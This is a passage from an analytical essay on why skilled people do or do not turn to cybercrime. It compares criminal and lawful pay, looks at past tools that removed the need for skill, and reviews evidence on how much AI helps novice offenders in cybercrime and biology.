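Gangs advertise jobs on underground forums, and job seekers post résumés there. *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025), by the security company Kaspersky, analysed 2,225 of these posts from January 2023 to June 2025. Reverse engineers, who take finished software apart to learn how it works, averaged over $5,000 a month. Penetration testers, who look for ways into a company's network, averaged $4,000, and developers $2,000. Advertisements from 2020 to 2022 also offered developers $2,000,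 according to Kaspersky's *Developers, attackers and designers topped the list* (2023). For that earlier period, Kaspersky found no significant difference between the median pay of IT professionals in criminal and lawful jobs, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminal groups wooing hackers with seven-figure salaries and holiday pay*.

In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, a Russian-speaking group that used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The chats are better evidence of what a gang pays than advertisements, which are only promises. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) found one manager's monthly budget of $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. The 16 people in the reverse engineering team shared $23,347, less than $1,500 each and under a third of the pay that Kaspersky later found for that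 skill. According to Krebs on Security (2022), most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. The same manager knew of coders earning $5,000 to $10,000, but complained that forum users accused Conti of "recruiting galley slaves".

Programmers in the region can usually earn at least as much from lawful work as from cybercrime. The median IT salary in Russia was $2,361 a month in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian IT Wages Stagnate as Growth Falls Behind Inflation* (2026), and pay outside the big cities averaged about $2,050. In Ukraine, the median developer earned $3,500 in June 2026, about the same as two years earlier, according to dev.ua's *Salaries for beginners increased by $100* (2026). Pay is much higher in the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median for information security analysts at about $125,000 a year in May 2024.

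| Work | Pay per month | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal reverse engineer | Over $5,000 | Average in forum posts, 2023–25 |
| Criminal penetration tester | $4,000 | Average in forum posts, 2023–25 |
| Criminal developer | $2,000 | Average in forum posts, 2023–25 |
| Most Conti employees | $1,000–2,000 | Leaked chats, 2020–22 |
| Some Conti coders | $5,000–10,000 | A manager's remark, 2021 |
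| Lawful IT specialist, Russia | $2,361 | Median, 2025 |
| Lawful developer, Ukraine | $3,500 | Median, June 2026 |
| Lawful security analyst, United States | About $10,400 | Median, May 2024 |

On these figures, an American security analyst who took the best-paid criminal job in Kaspersky's study would lose about half their income. A Ukrainian developer doing the same work for a gang would lose about 40%. A Russian developer would lose little, and a Russian reverse engineer might earn twice the national median, though reverse engineers probably earn more than the median in lawful jobs too. The figures come from different years and cover different mixes of jobs, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

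### What advertised pay leaves out

Dangerous jobs usually pay extra to compensate for the risk. Criminal employers in Russia and Ukraine seem to pay little or nothing extra for the risk of prison. Their staff may believe they won't be arrested, or may be unable to get a lawful job at the going rate.

Some recruits do not know that the job is criminal. Conti advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and its managers gave recruits vague or false accounts of the work. Staff wondered why their employer paid them in cryptocurrency and never told them its name. People in that position cannot weigh a lawful career against crime, because they think the job is lawful.

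Wage figures also leave out people who take a share of the proceeds. Conti's partners, who broke into the victims' networks, commonly kept 80% of a ransom. Gray and colleagues traced $1.2 million to one senior member and consider that total incomplete. A salaried developer on $2,000 a month would need 50 years to earn as much. For someone who expects to become a partner, the relevant comparison is between lawful pay and a small chance of a fortune. Becker observed that offenders tend to like risk, which suggests that such a chance may appeal to them more than its average value would justify.

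The figures also don't measure what people give up, since many can do both kinds of work. *Entanglement* (Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues, 2022) matched usernames on a lawful internet marketing forum with those on cybercrime forums. At least 7.2% of the marketing forum's users had also commented on a cybercrime forum, though most had commented only a little. Posting a comment is not a crime, but building a website or translating a text looks the same whoever the customer is. A freelancer who accepts an occasional criminal customer gives up almost no lawful earnings, so T in the choice rule is close to zero.

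The people who post résumés bear little resemblance to Amodei's PhD with a promising career. Their median age is 24, some are teenagers, and 69% name no preferred kind of work. Résumés outnumber vacancies 55% to 45%, which Kaspersky attributes to layoffs and an influx of younger applicants. A promising 24-year-old, like Toby's schoolboy, has a whole career ahead to protect, even with less to lose today, so the forums probably attract young people who do not expect such a career. The forums are also a poor guide to the most skilled criminals, who have less need to advertise because they can find partners through people they already trust.

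### Dull work

Many jobs in cybercrime need little skill. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran "booter" services, which charge customers for knocking websites and home internet connections offline, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from cybercrime forums. A very small group of people finds new weaknesses in computer systems. Far more people use or resell what that group produces, and others keep the servers running, answer complaints and ban troublesome customers.

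The providers spent most of their time on tedious maintenance. One liked being able to "sit in my chair, smoke weed and still make money", but others grew bored and stopped. Hackers admire technical mastery and have little respect for looking after a server. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that more people leave cybercrime communities through burnout than through the justice system.

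The interviews covered only English-language services, whose operators may differ from established organised criminals. But Conti's chats suggest a large gang has the same problem. A manager warned a new tester that the work was easy but monotonous, staff complained of working for days without a break, and so many left that the group was always recruiting.

The tedium of cybercrime further deters skilled people, who could do something more interesting for the same money. It has much less effect on people whose lawful alternative is equally dull and pays worse, which may be why Kaspersky found so many applicants willing to do anything.

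### Why skilled cybercriminals cluster in a few countries

If lawful prospects restrain skilled people, highly technical crime should be most common where schools produce many good programmers but employers have few good jobs for them. The Oxford sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus came to a similar view after interviewing more than 200 people, including investigators and former cybercriminals, for his book *Industry of Anonymity* (2018). Former Soviet countries had inherited strong technical education, but their economies offered graduates too few well-paid jobs. Their authorities also seldom prosecuted crimes against foreigners.

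*Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey that asked 92 investigators and intelligence specialists to name the countries that were the main sources of five kinds of profit-driven cybercrime. They rated each country they named for the impact of its offences and for its offenders' professionalism and technical skill. The researchers combined these ratings with the number of nominations to give each country a score out of 100.

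For technical products and services, such as writing malicious software, Russia scored 82, Ukraine 53, China 40 and the United States 28. Nigeria scored only 8 in that category but had the highest score for scams, at 52. Poor job prospects may lead people to crime in both Nigeria and Russia, and education may determine which kinds of crime they are able to commit.

Other scores fit less well. India trains many engineers and pays most of them modestly, but it scored only 4 for technical products and services. Its large lawful software industry may employ people who would otherwise be tempted by cybercrime, or its criminals may lack the contacts and protection available in Russia. The United States has some of the best-paid programmers in the world and still came fourth. But the index does not adjust for population, and the United States has about eight times as many people as Ukraine had in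 2021, so an American programmer may be much less likely to offend than a Ukrainian one. Bruce and colleagues did not test these explanations and left the causes to future research.

Protection from prosecution probably matters at least as much as wages. Russian cybercriminals write malware that spares computers in former Soviet countries, to avoid attention from their own authorities. If the police at home are not interested, c in the choice rule is close to zero, and even a programmer with a good salary and a family risks very little. Conti's members behaved as if they felt safe, moving millions of dollars through cryptocurrency exchanges that check customers' identities, including one based in the United States.

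Even without making an arrest, foreign governments can threaten some of what cybercriminals stand to lose. In February 2023, the United States and Britain named and sanctioned seven members of Trickbot, a group closely tied to Conti. People sanctioned this way can still live comfortably in Russia, but they can no longer travel or bank freely abroad, and lawful foreign employers are unlikely to hire them.

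### Lawful uses for the same skill

Companies have tried to raise the opportunity cost of crime directly through bug bounty programmes, in which they pay outsiders who report security flaws in their products. Anyone may take part without a degree or an interview, which suits young and self-taught people whom employers might reject. A successful report also builds a public reputation, which can lead to a job and gives the person more to lose by turning to crime.

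No one knows how much bug bounty programmes reduce crime. Allodi's best evidence, in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), came from a Russian criminal market where members sold code that exploits software flaws. He gained access and collected prices from 2010 to 2017, which ranged from $150 to $8,000. These were similar to or higher than what lawful programmes paid for comparable flaws, so bounties did not outbid criminals. Allodi also notes that earlier research had not established whether such programmes deter attacks.

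Most of the code on this market used flaws that were already public, whereas a company normally pays a bounty only to the first person who reports a flaw it did not know about. Someone who is good at turning known flaws into working tools therefore needs a job to earn lawful pay from that skill, since bounties don't normally reward it.

The market also grew while Google, Facebook and Microsoft were running bounty programmes. Allodi found that prices and the number of participants both rose, which suggests that demand was growing. If lawful work had been drawing sellers away faster than new ones arrived, prices might have risen while the number of sellers fell. Bounties may still have kept some people out, since the market could have grown faster without them.

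Security jobs offer far more than an occasional bounty, and the wage figures suggest that they should attract most people who can get them. But researchers have not followed similar groups of young hackers with and without these jobs to see how many offend.

### Well-paid people who attacked anyway

In 2023 three Americans who helped ransomware victims for a living began attacking companies themselves. CyberScoop reports that Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia and Kevin Martin negotiated ransoms at DigitalMint. The third man, Angelo Martino, was also a negotiator at DigitalMint. The headline of Ars Technica's *How to trade your $214,000 cybersecurity job for a jail cell* (2025) gives an idea of what such work pays.

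The three men did not have to write any ransomware, because the developers of BlackCat let them use theirs in return for 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left each man about $320,000 after the developers took their share. Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in 2025, and both pleaded guilty that December. Each received four years in prison in spring 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Goldberg had tried to escape abroad, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries.

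While Martino negotiated for five of his employer's clients, he also secretly told the attackers how much each was prepared to pay, and the attackers gave him a share. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July 2026, and the authorities seized about $10 million of his assets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. At $214,000 a year, he would have needed more than 46 years to earn $10 million.

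Under the choice rule, a good salary can fail to deter. The men kept their jobs while they offended, so T was close to zero. For someone on $214,000, four years in prison would cost $856,000 in pay, and losing the $320,000 share would bring the total to about $1.18 million. If only money counted and the attack was sure to succeed, it was worth attempting for anyone who put the chance of capture below about 27%. If a conviction also halved the person's pay for ten years after release, that threshold would fall to about 14%. Incident responders see many ransoms paid and few attackers arrested, so these men could easily have believed that their own risk was even lower.

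Their careers also made the crimes easier. Like Cressey's embezzlers, Martino could betray his clients only because they trusted him with their secrets, and all three men knew from experience how companies respond to an attack. We cannot infer from three cases how often their colleagues commit such crimes, but the cases show that high pay and professional experience do not rule them out, even in a country that prosecutes them.

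### How common is skilled offending?

No one has counted how many people with advanced computer skills use them for crime, but the number who do the most technical work seems small. Allodi's data included only 23 sellers of attack code on one prominent market over seven years. Conti, which attacked thousands of organisations, had 87 salaried employees in July 2021, mostly low-level coders and testers, plus partners who were not on the payroll. Even if hundreds of similar groups existed, their skilled members would be a tiny fraction of the millions of people who write software for a living.

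The skilled people who do turn to cybercrime still cause a great deal of damage. Americans reported over $20 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, although much of that came from scams that need little technical skill. Offenders can copy software and use it against many victims, so even if lawful work kept 99% of skilled people out of crime, the remaining 1% could be enough to supply all the other offenders.

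The pattern across countries and jobs is more informative than the low total, which, as with biologists, does not prove that the filter is responsible. The filter should be strongest for a security analyst in the United States, who would usually lose money by taking a gang's wage and could go to prison for it. It is weaker for a young Russian programmer whose lawful pay is about the same as a gang's wage and whose own police will leave them alone. It is also weak for anyone who can commit cybercrime in the evenings, expects a share of a large ransom and feels sure of staying anonymous.

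Unlike a biological attack, ransomware offers a skilled person money and a chance to keep their ordinary life. Many ransomware groups say they avoid hospitals. Conti had such a rule, but in May 2021 it attacked Ireland's health service, disrupting several hospitals and forcing them to cancel many outpatient clinics. Its members may not have wanted anyone to die, but they still put patients at risk for money.

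## What happened when earlier tools removed the need for skill?

If careers deter skilled people from crime, a tool that replaces the skill a crime requires should draw in offenders with less to lose and make that crime more common. Past cases can test this, because several crimes stopped requiring skill before AI could help anyone commit them. Home printers let untrained people counterfeit banknotes, a method that spread on social media let them steal certain cars, and ready-made software let them attack websites.

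### Counterfeiting with a home printer

In the early 1990s, about 90% of the counterfeit notes made in the United States came from printing presses. According to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), this was usually professional work because it required skill and special equipment. Professionals had to print large numbers of notes to recover their costs, and the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, could usually trace a large print run to its source.

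Counterfeiters had only just begun to use ink-jet printers. Between October 1992 and June 1993 the Secret Service recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases involving them, worth about $66,000 in total, or about $320 per case. The council's experts still thought casual counterfeiters were a greater threat than professionals, because thousands of scattered people making a few notes each would leave no pattern to trace. They expected counterfeiting to attract people who weren't habitual criminals but who needed money, thought the risk was small and saw the crime as harmless.

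They were right about how many people would try. A Secret Service agent told Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Counterfeiting Using Personal Computers* (1998) that ink-jet notes made up 0.5% of the counterfeit money that people in the United States accepted as real in the 1995 fiscal year, 19% in 1997 and 43% in the first five months of 1998. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) describes the typical opportunist as a young adult who works alone, and puts the median age at "perhaps 18".

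According to the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006), the number of counterfeiting operations the Secret Service shut down in the United States rose from about 150 in 1995 to 611 in 2005. Operations using digital equipment rose from 29 to 598, while all others fell from about 124 to 13. Some of the digital operations probably belonged to experienced counterfeiters who had changed equipment, so not all of the increase came from new offenders.

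Losses from counterfeiting grew much less than the number of counterfeiting operations. The public accepted roughly $35 million in counterfeit notes in 1995 and $56 million in 2005, while the amount of genuine currency nearly doubled, so fake money became slightly rarer relative to real money.

| Likely makers of counterfeit dollars, 2005 | Passed in the US | Passed abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists and petty criminals, with home or office equipment | $31.3 million | $0.04 million |
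| Professional criminals, with printing presses | $23.5 million | $0.8 million |
| State-sponsored counterfeiters | $1.4 million | $3.9 million |

Amateurs caused just over half of the American losses, but professionals remained the main source of fake $100 notes. The professionals' true share may be higher. These figures are based on how each note was printed, so a professional who used an ink-jet printer would count as an amateur.

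Better banknotes and better-informed cashiers did more to contain computer counterfeiting than punishment did. In 1998 a typical computer counterfeiter faced less than a year in prison, because sentences depended on the amount seized and these cases rarely involved more than $2,000. The government redesigned the notes from 1996 onwards and taught the public how to check them. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, finds that Americans accepted $102 million in fake notes in 2023, but that the supply of genuine currency had grown faster. She estimates that at most one note in 40,000 was counterfeit, compared with an earlier estimate of one in 10,000 for 2005, and thinks the new designs and public education explain at least part of the fall. Amateurs were still willing to counterfeit money, but nearly 90% of the fakes of $20 and below were so poor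 that a brief look would have exposed them.

### An easier method that few people used

Home printing barely caught on as a way to counterfeit dollars outside the United States. Homemade notes made up 56% of the fake dollars that people accepted in the United States in 2005, but less than 1% of those accepted abroad. Even excluding state-sponsored notes, which were unusually numerous that year, homemade notes made up only about 5% of the fakes accepted abroad.

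The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) explains that foreign cash handlers check dollars more carefully than Americans do, so a counterfeiter abroad has to produce better notes, which still requires presses, good paper and a large operation. In the choice rule, the printer made the attempt cheaper everywhere but raised q, the chance of success, much less abroad. People with little to lose had the same equipment in both places but used it mainly in the United States, where their notes were more likely to pass.

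The comparison is weakened because the Secret Service receives much less complete data from other countries, and because a teenager in Paris or Toronto who wanted to print money would probably have printed the local currency. The low foreign figure is therefore good evidence that careful checking deters amateurs from copying dollars, but it does little to show that amateurs abroad were more honest.

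3D-printed firearms are a less clear example. Designs have circulated online since 2013, but in the United States someone who wants a gun for a crime can often get a factory-made one more easily. Police do recover printed guns, but official counts of homemade guns usually combine them with guns assembled from bought parts, so the counts can't show how many people took up printing. If few criminals have, the most likely reason is that another weapon suits them better, which is also the reason Olvera gives for the rarity of biological attacks. Printing removes a more important barrier in countries where guns are hard to buy, so low use in the United States would tell us little about use there.

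### A car theft that anyone could copy

About two dozen Hyundai and Kia models from 2011 to 2022 lacked electronic immobilisers, a common anti-theft device. Some of these cars had been on the road for about ten years before social media posts showed people how to steal them. Thefts of certain models then rose tenfold in about three years, according to KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia’s new anti-theft software*. The cars had not changed, so people had previously lacked either the knowledge or the idea of using it. The posts may have given people a motive as well as the ability, by making car theft look like fun.

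Insurers' figures do not show who stole the cars. Police in several cities reported that many of the people they arrested were teenagers, whom the press called "Kia Boys". Arrests may overstate teenagers' share of the thefts, because teenagers who joyride may be easier to catch than professionals who steal cars to sell. By February 2023 the US road safety regulator had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. An inexperienced thief can do more damage than a professional, because the professional wants to deliver the car intact.

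CollisionWeek's *Highway Loss Data Institute Reports Software Update Lowering Theft Rate* (2024) reports that the manufacturers began to offer a free software fix that month. The fix lets the car start only if the owner's key or an identical copy is in the ignition. By December 2023 about 30% of the eligible cars had it, and their owners made 53% fewer theft claims than owners of cars without it, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. The first analysis found 64% fewer claims for theft of the whole car.

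The fix probably reduced overall theft by less than these comparisons suggest. If 30% of cars became 53% less likely to produce a claim and nothing else changed, total claims would fall by about 16%. They would fall by less if thieves switched to cars without the fix, which the warning stickers in the windows of repaired cars might encourage.

A later analysis found a 52% difference in whole-car thefts. The Drive's *Hyundais and Kias Are Harder to Steal Now* reports that vandalism claims had risen, probably because many attempted thefts failed. Thieves still had a motive after the fix, and once the method was public, people kept trying it even on cars where it no longer worked.

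### Teenagers and attacks for hire

Hacking lost its need for skill in stages. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that in the 1980s and early 1990s a tiny number of fairly skilled people committed a small number of very disruptive crimes, mostly with tools they had built themselves. In 1998 seven members of one hacker group told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, a claim Schneier calls partly bravado.

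During the 1990s more beginners joined, including the script kiddies described earlier. The ready-made tools they relied on were hard to set up, so a second business grew up helping customers use them. Sellers then found it more profitable to do the work themselves and sell the result. A customer who buys crime as a service needs a little money and no technical skill.

Booter services, which carry out attacks for hire, are the best-studied example. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that subscriptions start at a few dollars a month and that the services carry out hundreds of thousands of attacks a year. Some customers use them to push opponents out of online games or to disrupt school exams. Police prefer warnings to prosecution because they believe most customers are minors. Vu and colleagues have no data on age, but they found that customers took few precautions.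 Only about 2% of visits to seized websites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

Most of these attacks last 5 to 10 minutes and are too weak to bring down a major website, though some have done serious harm. The customers depend on a much smaller group of providers, and two services accounted for over half of the attacks that providers reported. Many providers had started as customers, so buying an attack can be a first step towards more skilled crime.

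In December 2022 police forces in several countries seized the websites of 48 booter services, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40%, though part of the fall may have been the usual Christmas dip, and recovered in about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on attacks, and all 11 of the seized services returned.

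The seizures hurt the businesses. The services that came back had 80 to 90% fewer visitors, and more users began to worry about arrest. Of the 23 services that stayed closed after the first round, two gave up openly, and their operators offered their websites and code for sale or looked for freelance work. One advertised experience in half a dozen programming languages. The filter should work this way, since a programmer with a lawful alternative has a reason to leave when crime becomes riskier. But these are only two cases, and new services soon replaced the ones that had closed.

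A much cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booter services that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

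Many users had wrongly believed that buying an attack was legal. The thought of losing a future career cannot deter a 15-year-old who does not know it is at risk. The warnings may have worked by making users fear arrest or by appealing to their wish to obey the law. Either explanation suggests that many of the newcomers, unlike Amodei's disturbed loner, were ordinary teenagers who had plenty to lose and had not thought about it.

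### Who joined, and how much harm they did

People took up the new methods quickly, but well after the weaknesses appeared. Ink-jet counterfeits went from almost nothing to over two-fifths of fake money in less than three years, and thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose tenfold in about the same time. Old banknotes had already been easy to copy for anyone with the right machine, and the cars had already been easy to steal, but many people started only once the equipment was cheap or the method was famous. A few years of little misuse after a new tool appears are therefore not much reassurance.

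The new counterfeiters were still a tiny fraction of the people who could have taken up the crime. In 1998, 40% of American families had a computer good enough for counterfeiting, and a suitable printer cost as little as $200. In 2005, the Secret Service arrested 3,717 people for counterfeiting of all kinds. If 40 million homes had the equipment by then, that was about one arrest for every 11,000 homes. Few people had both the ability and the motive to counterfeit, even though it offered direct financial gain.

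The newcomers may not have been more willing to offend than the trained people they joined. If 250,000 Americans could run a printing press in 1995, the Secret Service shut down one non-digital operation for every 2,000 of them that year, or about 124 in total. In 2005 it shut down one digital operation for every 67,000 of our 40 million homes with the equipment. On these rough numbers, people with the skill offended far more often than people with only the equipment. The comparison would reverse only if the authorities caught nearly all the professionals and fewer than about 3% of the amateurs, which is possible because amateurs are hard to trace.

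If trained printers did offend more, Lochner's model could explain why, since knowing how to run a press greatly increases what a counterfeiter can make. Printers also earned ordinary wages, so they had less to lose than a virologist would. The filter may therefore have been weak in this trade from the start, in which case home printing increased the number of offenders mainly by making more people able to offend.

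Each amateur usually did less harm than a professional, but this was partly because the method limited the damage. A person who prints a few $20 notes can't steal much. Where the method set no such limit, as with driving a stolen car at high speed, lack of skill did not make the offender less dangerous. In hacking, the people who wrote the tools or ran the services still mattered most, because one of them could supply thousands of customers.

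### Why mass harm may be different

People commit these crimes for common motives, such as money, excitement or revenge on a rival in a game. Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. If a tool gave millions of people the ability to do so, a much smaller fraction of them would therefore use it that way than used home printers to counterfeit money. We can't estimate that fraction from counterfeiters, car thieves or gamers, because most of them would presumably be horrified by the idea.

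Small crimes are also easy to practise. A counterfeiter whose note looks wrong loses only a sheet of paper and can print another, and a customer whose attack fails can try again. Someone planning a mass attack may need months for each attempt and gets little useful feedback before the end. A busy cashier will often accept a poor copy of a $20 note without looking at it, while a difficult weapon may do nothing unless it is made well. Tools that remove only part of the need for skill could therefore have a large effect on petty crime and almost none on mass harm, until they become good enough to guide a beginner through every step.

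The slow arrival of defences is less reassuring. The first redesigned banknotes appeared about four years after ink-jet counterfeits began to spread, and many Americans lost a little money in the meantime. The carmakers' fix came about two years after thefts began to surge, and ten months later some 70% of eligible cars still did not have it. Society can tolerate thousands of small crimes while it works out a response, but even a few successful mass attacks would do too much harm, so defences against them would have to exist before new tools let unskilled people carry them out.

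These examples are also famous because deskilling led to a visible rise in crime. When a tool makes a crime easier but nobody uses it for that purpose, there are no arrests to count and little reason to study it. This selection effect makes past deskilling look more dangerous than it usually was, and good contrary cases may be scarce partly because few people have looked for them.

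## How far does AI supply the skill that offenders lack?

AI systems might lower the skill needed for many crimes at once, because they can answer questions on almost any subject, write software and suggest why something has gone wrong. By contrast, a home printer replaced one skill, and a booter service sells one kind of attack. Whether AI systems weaken the filter depends on who gains most from them and what those people could already do.

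Uplift is measured against the other help available, so a chatbot that only repeats what a novice would have found online in an hour provides almost none, however alarming its answers look. The result also depends on which comparison researchers choose. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much the company's new model, Beam, and another company's model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan a hypothetical biological weapon. A trial like this can show whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but not how much AI has added altogether. Even if each new model helps only slightly more than the last, the increases could add up to enough to turn novices into capable attackers.

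Even a large uplift bypasses the filter only if it reaches people with little skill. If AI doubled everyone's chance of success, attacks would become more dangerous, but the most capable attackers would still be the people with careers to lose. In the earlier example of a million people, the unskilled attackers' chance of success would have to rise elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%, for them to have as many successes in total as the two skilled attackers.

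### The parts of a skill

The word "skill" covers several things that offenders may lack, and AI may supply some of them without the others. One is knowledge of what to do, which people can write down and a chatbot can repeat. Another is troubleshooting, which means working out why an attempt failed and what to change. Manual practice matters mostly in a laboratory, where much of the work depends on know-how that is hard to put into words. Offenders may also need the patience to keep going through weeks of tedium and failure, and criminal contacts to provide partners, customers and a way to turn stolen data into money.

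A novice who lacks any one of the abilities a crime requires will fail. Someone with perfect instructions may still contaminate every sample, and someone with working ransomware still has to collect the ransom. If a crime requires four abilities and a novice has an independent one-in-ten chance of managing each, the chance of managing all four is one in 10,000. If AI made success at two of them certain, the chance would rise a hundredfold, to one in 100, but nearly all novices would still fail.

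### What forum members do with AI

The fullest evidence on cybercrime comes from Hughes and colleagues, who published their study of AI on criminal forums in March 2026 and later extended it to 10 July. They searched a database of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, collected over more than 15 years, for AI-related terms. This produced 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others.

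Forum members were keen to talk about AI but seldom described using it successfully for technical crimes. Sellers advertised chatbots made for criminals, and many people asked for free access. Hardly anyone reported learning to hack or building a working tool with the help of these products. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

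Members who could already program got more out of AI. They used it for routine code, often in their day jobs or hobbies, where it replaced searching for error messages and copying examples from websites. They got knowledge from AI but still had to do much of the troubleshooting themselves. Some warned that a person who doesn't understand the code won't know which part has broken or how to ask the chatbot to fix it.

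Beginners had less use for AI because it added little to the ready-made scripts they could already copy and the attacks they could already buy as a service. Hughes and colleagues argue that programming was never the main obstacle for most cybercrime businesses, which depend more on administration, marketing and dealing with customers. If they are right, deskilling had already removed most of the barrier that people expected AI to remove.

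The most common uses were in low-paying schemes that people had already largely automated. Members filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran fake social media accounts and wrote messages for romance scams. They still spent a lot of time editing the output, and some of the schemes they shared earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

AI use grew quickly from January 2026, when many forum members began programming with Anthropic's Claude, much as the lawful software industry did. The researchers analysed another 575 threads to see what had changed. Newcomers still complained that they could not produce anything useful without expertise. Another common complaint came from people who had finished a program with AI help but couldn't find a way to make money from it.

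Chatbots also did not replace the forums as a place to learn. Newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the information, and several members were annoyed by posts that a chatbot had obviously written. This matters for the filter because an apprenticeship among criminals provides skill and contacts without a lawful career, as it did for Letkemann's safecrackers.

These forums are open to anyone, so the study is weak evidence about closed groups and large ransomware gangs. People who find a profitable use for AI also have a good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a trade in tools and guides, as earlier ones did, and they found no such trade. Skilled members' reports that AI saves them time may also be unreliable. In an early 2025 experiment, experienced programmers expected AI to speed up their work, but it made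 them 19% slower.

Tests of the models themselves also found limited help, at least while safeguards were in place. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with series of requests about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. In 88.5% of responses, the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% of responses contained material that an offender could use immediately, but the figure was 22.5% for models without safeguards. The low overall figure is therefore partly due to safeguards rather than a lack of capability.

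Mai and colleagues also varied whether the supposed criminal was a person with few technical skills, a technically skilled person or an organised group. The models gave about the same amount of help in each case. But no human offenders or novices took part, so the tests cannot show whether a beginner would have known how to use the answers.

### Unskilled offenders who used AI

Some people with little technical skill have used AI to commit computer crimes. In an early case, in October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a suspended sentence to Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no IT training who had created malware with help from generative AI. He had hoped to make money from ransomware, but investigators found no sign that his program had harmed anyone.

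In February 2025, Japanese police announced the arrest of three teenagers, aged 14 to 16, over a scheme to open mobile phone lines through other people's accounts. Police said the boys had used ChatGPT to help with the program that logged in to the accounts. The scheme also needed stolen passwords, which the boys had bought online, so they still depended on other criminals.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a person in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but seemed unable to build or repair its more difficult parts without Claude. Another offender used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded ransoms, some above $500,000. The report also describes North Korean workers who got programming jobs at foreign companies, though some could not write basic code or professional English without AI. AI supplied the technical knowledge,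 while the state provided organisation and protection.

Amazon's security researchers reported a larger case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers looked for devices with weak passwords and moved on when a target was better protected. AI let them attack far more victims than they could have by hand, but it didn't make them good at difficult attacks.

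These cases are compatible with the forum study, since most beginners may get little from AI while a few use it very effectively. In cybercrime, a few offenders can reach hundreds of victims. The cases show that a person can sell or use fairly sophisticated malware without being able to write it, but not how often this happens, because companies choose which incidents to publish. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms also have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

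All of this evidence predates the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra, released after the forum data end, is the first model OpenAI (2026) rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can earn this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a high-level goal.

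A person using an AI that met the second condition would need little besides a motive. The rating alone does not show which condition Astra met. It also describes what the model itself can do, and safeguards may keep most users from getting that level of help. Still, the forum members' advice that beginners must learn to program first was about tools that needed an informed user, and it may not hold for a system that can test and correct its own work.

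### Novices with questions to answer

The evidence about uplift is better in biology, because researchers there have compared novices given AI with novices who had only the internet. The gains are clearest on tasks done at a computer.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

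AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

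The experts were not allowed to use AI, so the result compares assisted novices with unassisted specialists. In practice, a virologist could use the same models. The trial shows that AI can supply knowledge that once took years to acquire, but it does not show that experts have lost their advantage.

Novices using AI often scored lower than AI models working alone. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Some novices probably asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers. This suggests that novices could gain a good deal more from the same models with practice, or from a system that needed less direction.

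The novices were also poor judges of their own work. When they said they were completely confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without it about 35%. A wrong answer matters little in a test but can waste weeks in a laboratory, and a novice who is sure of it has no reason to check it.
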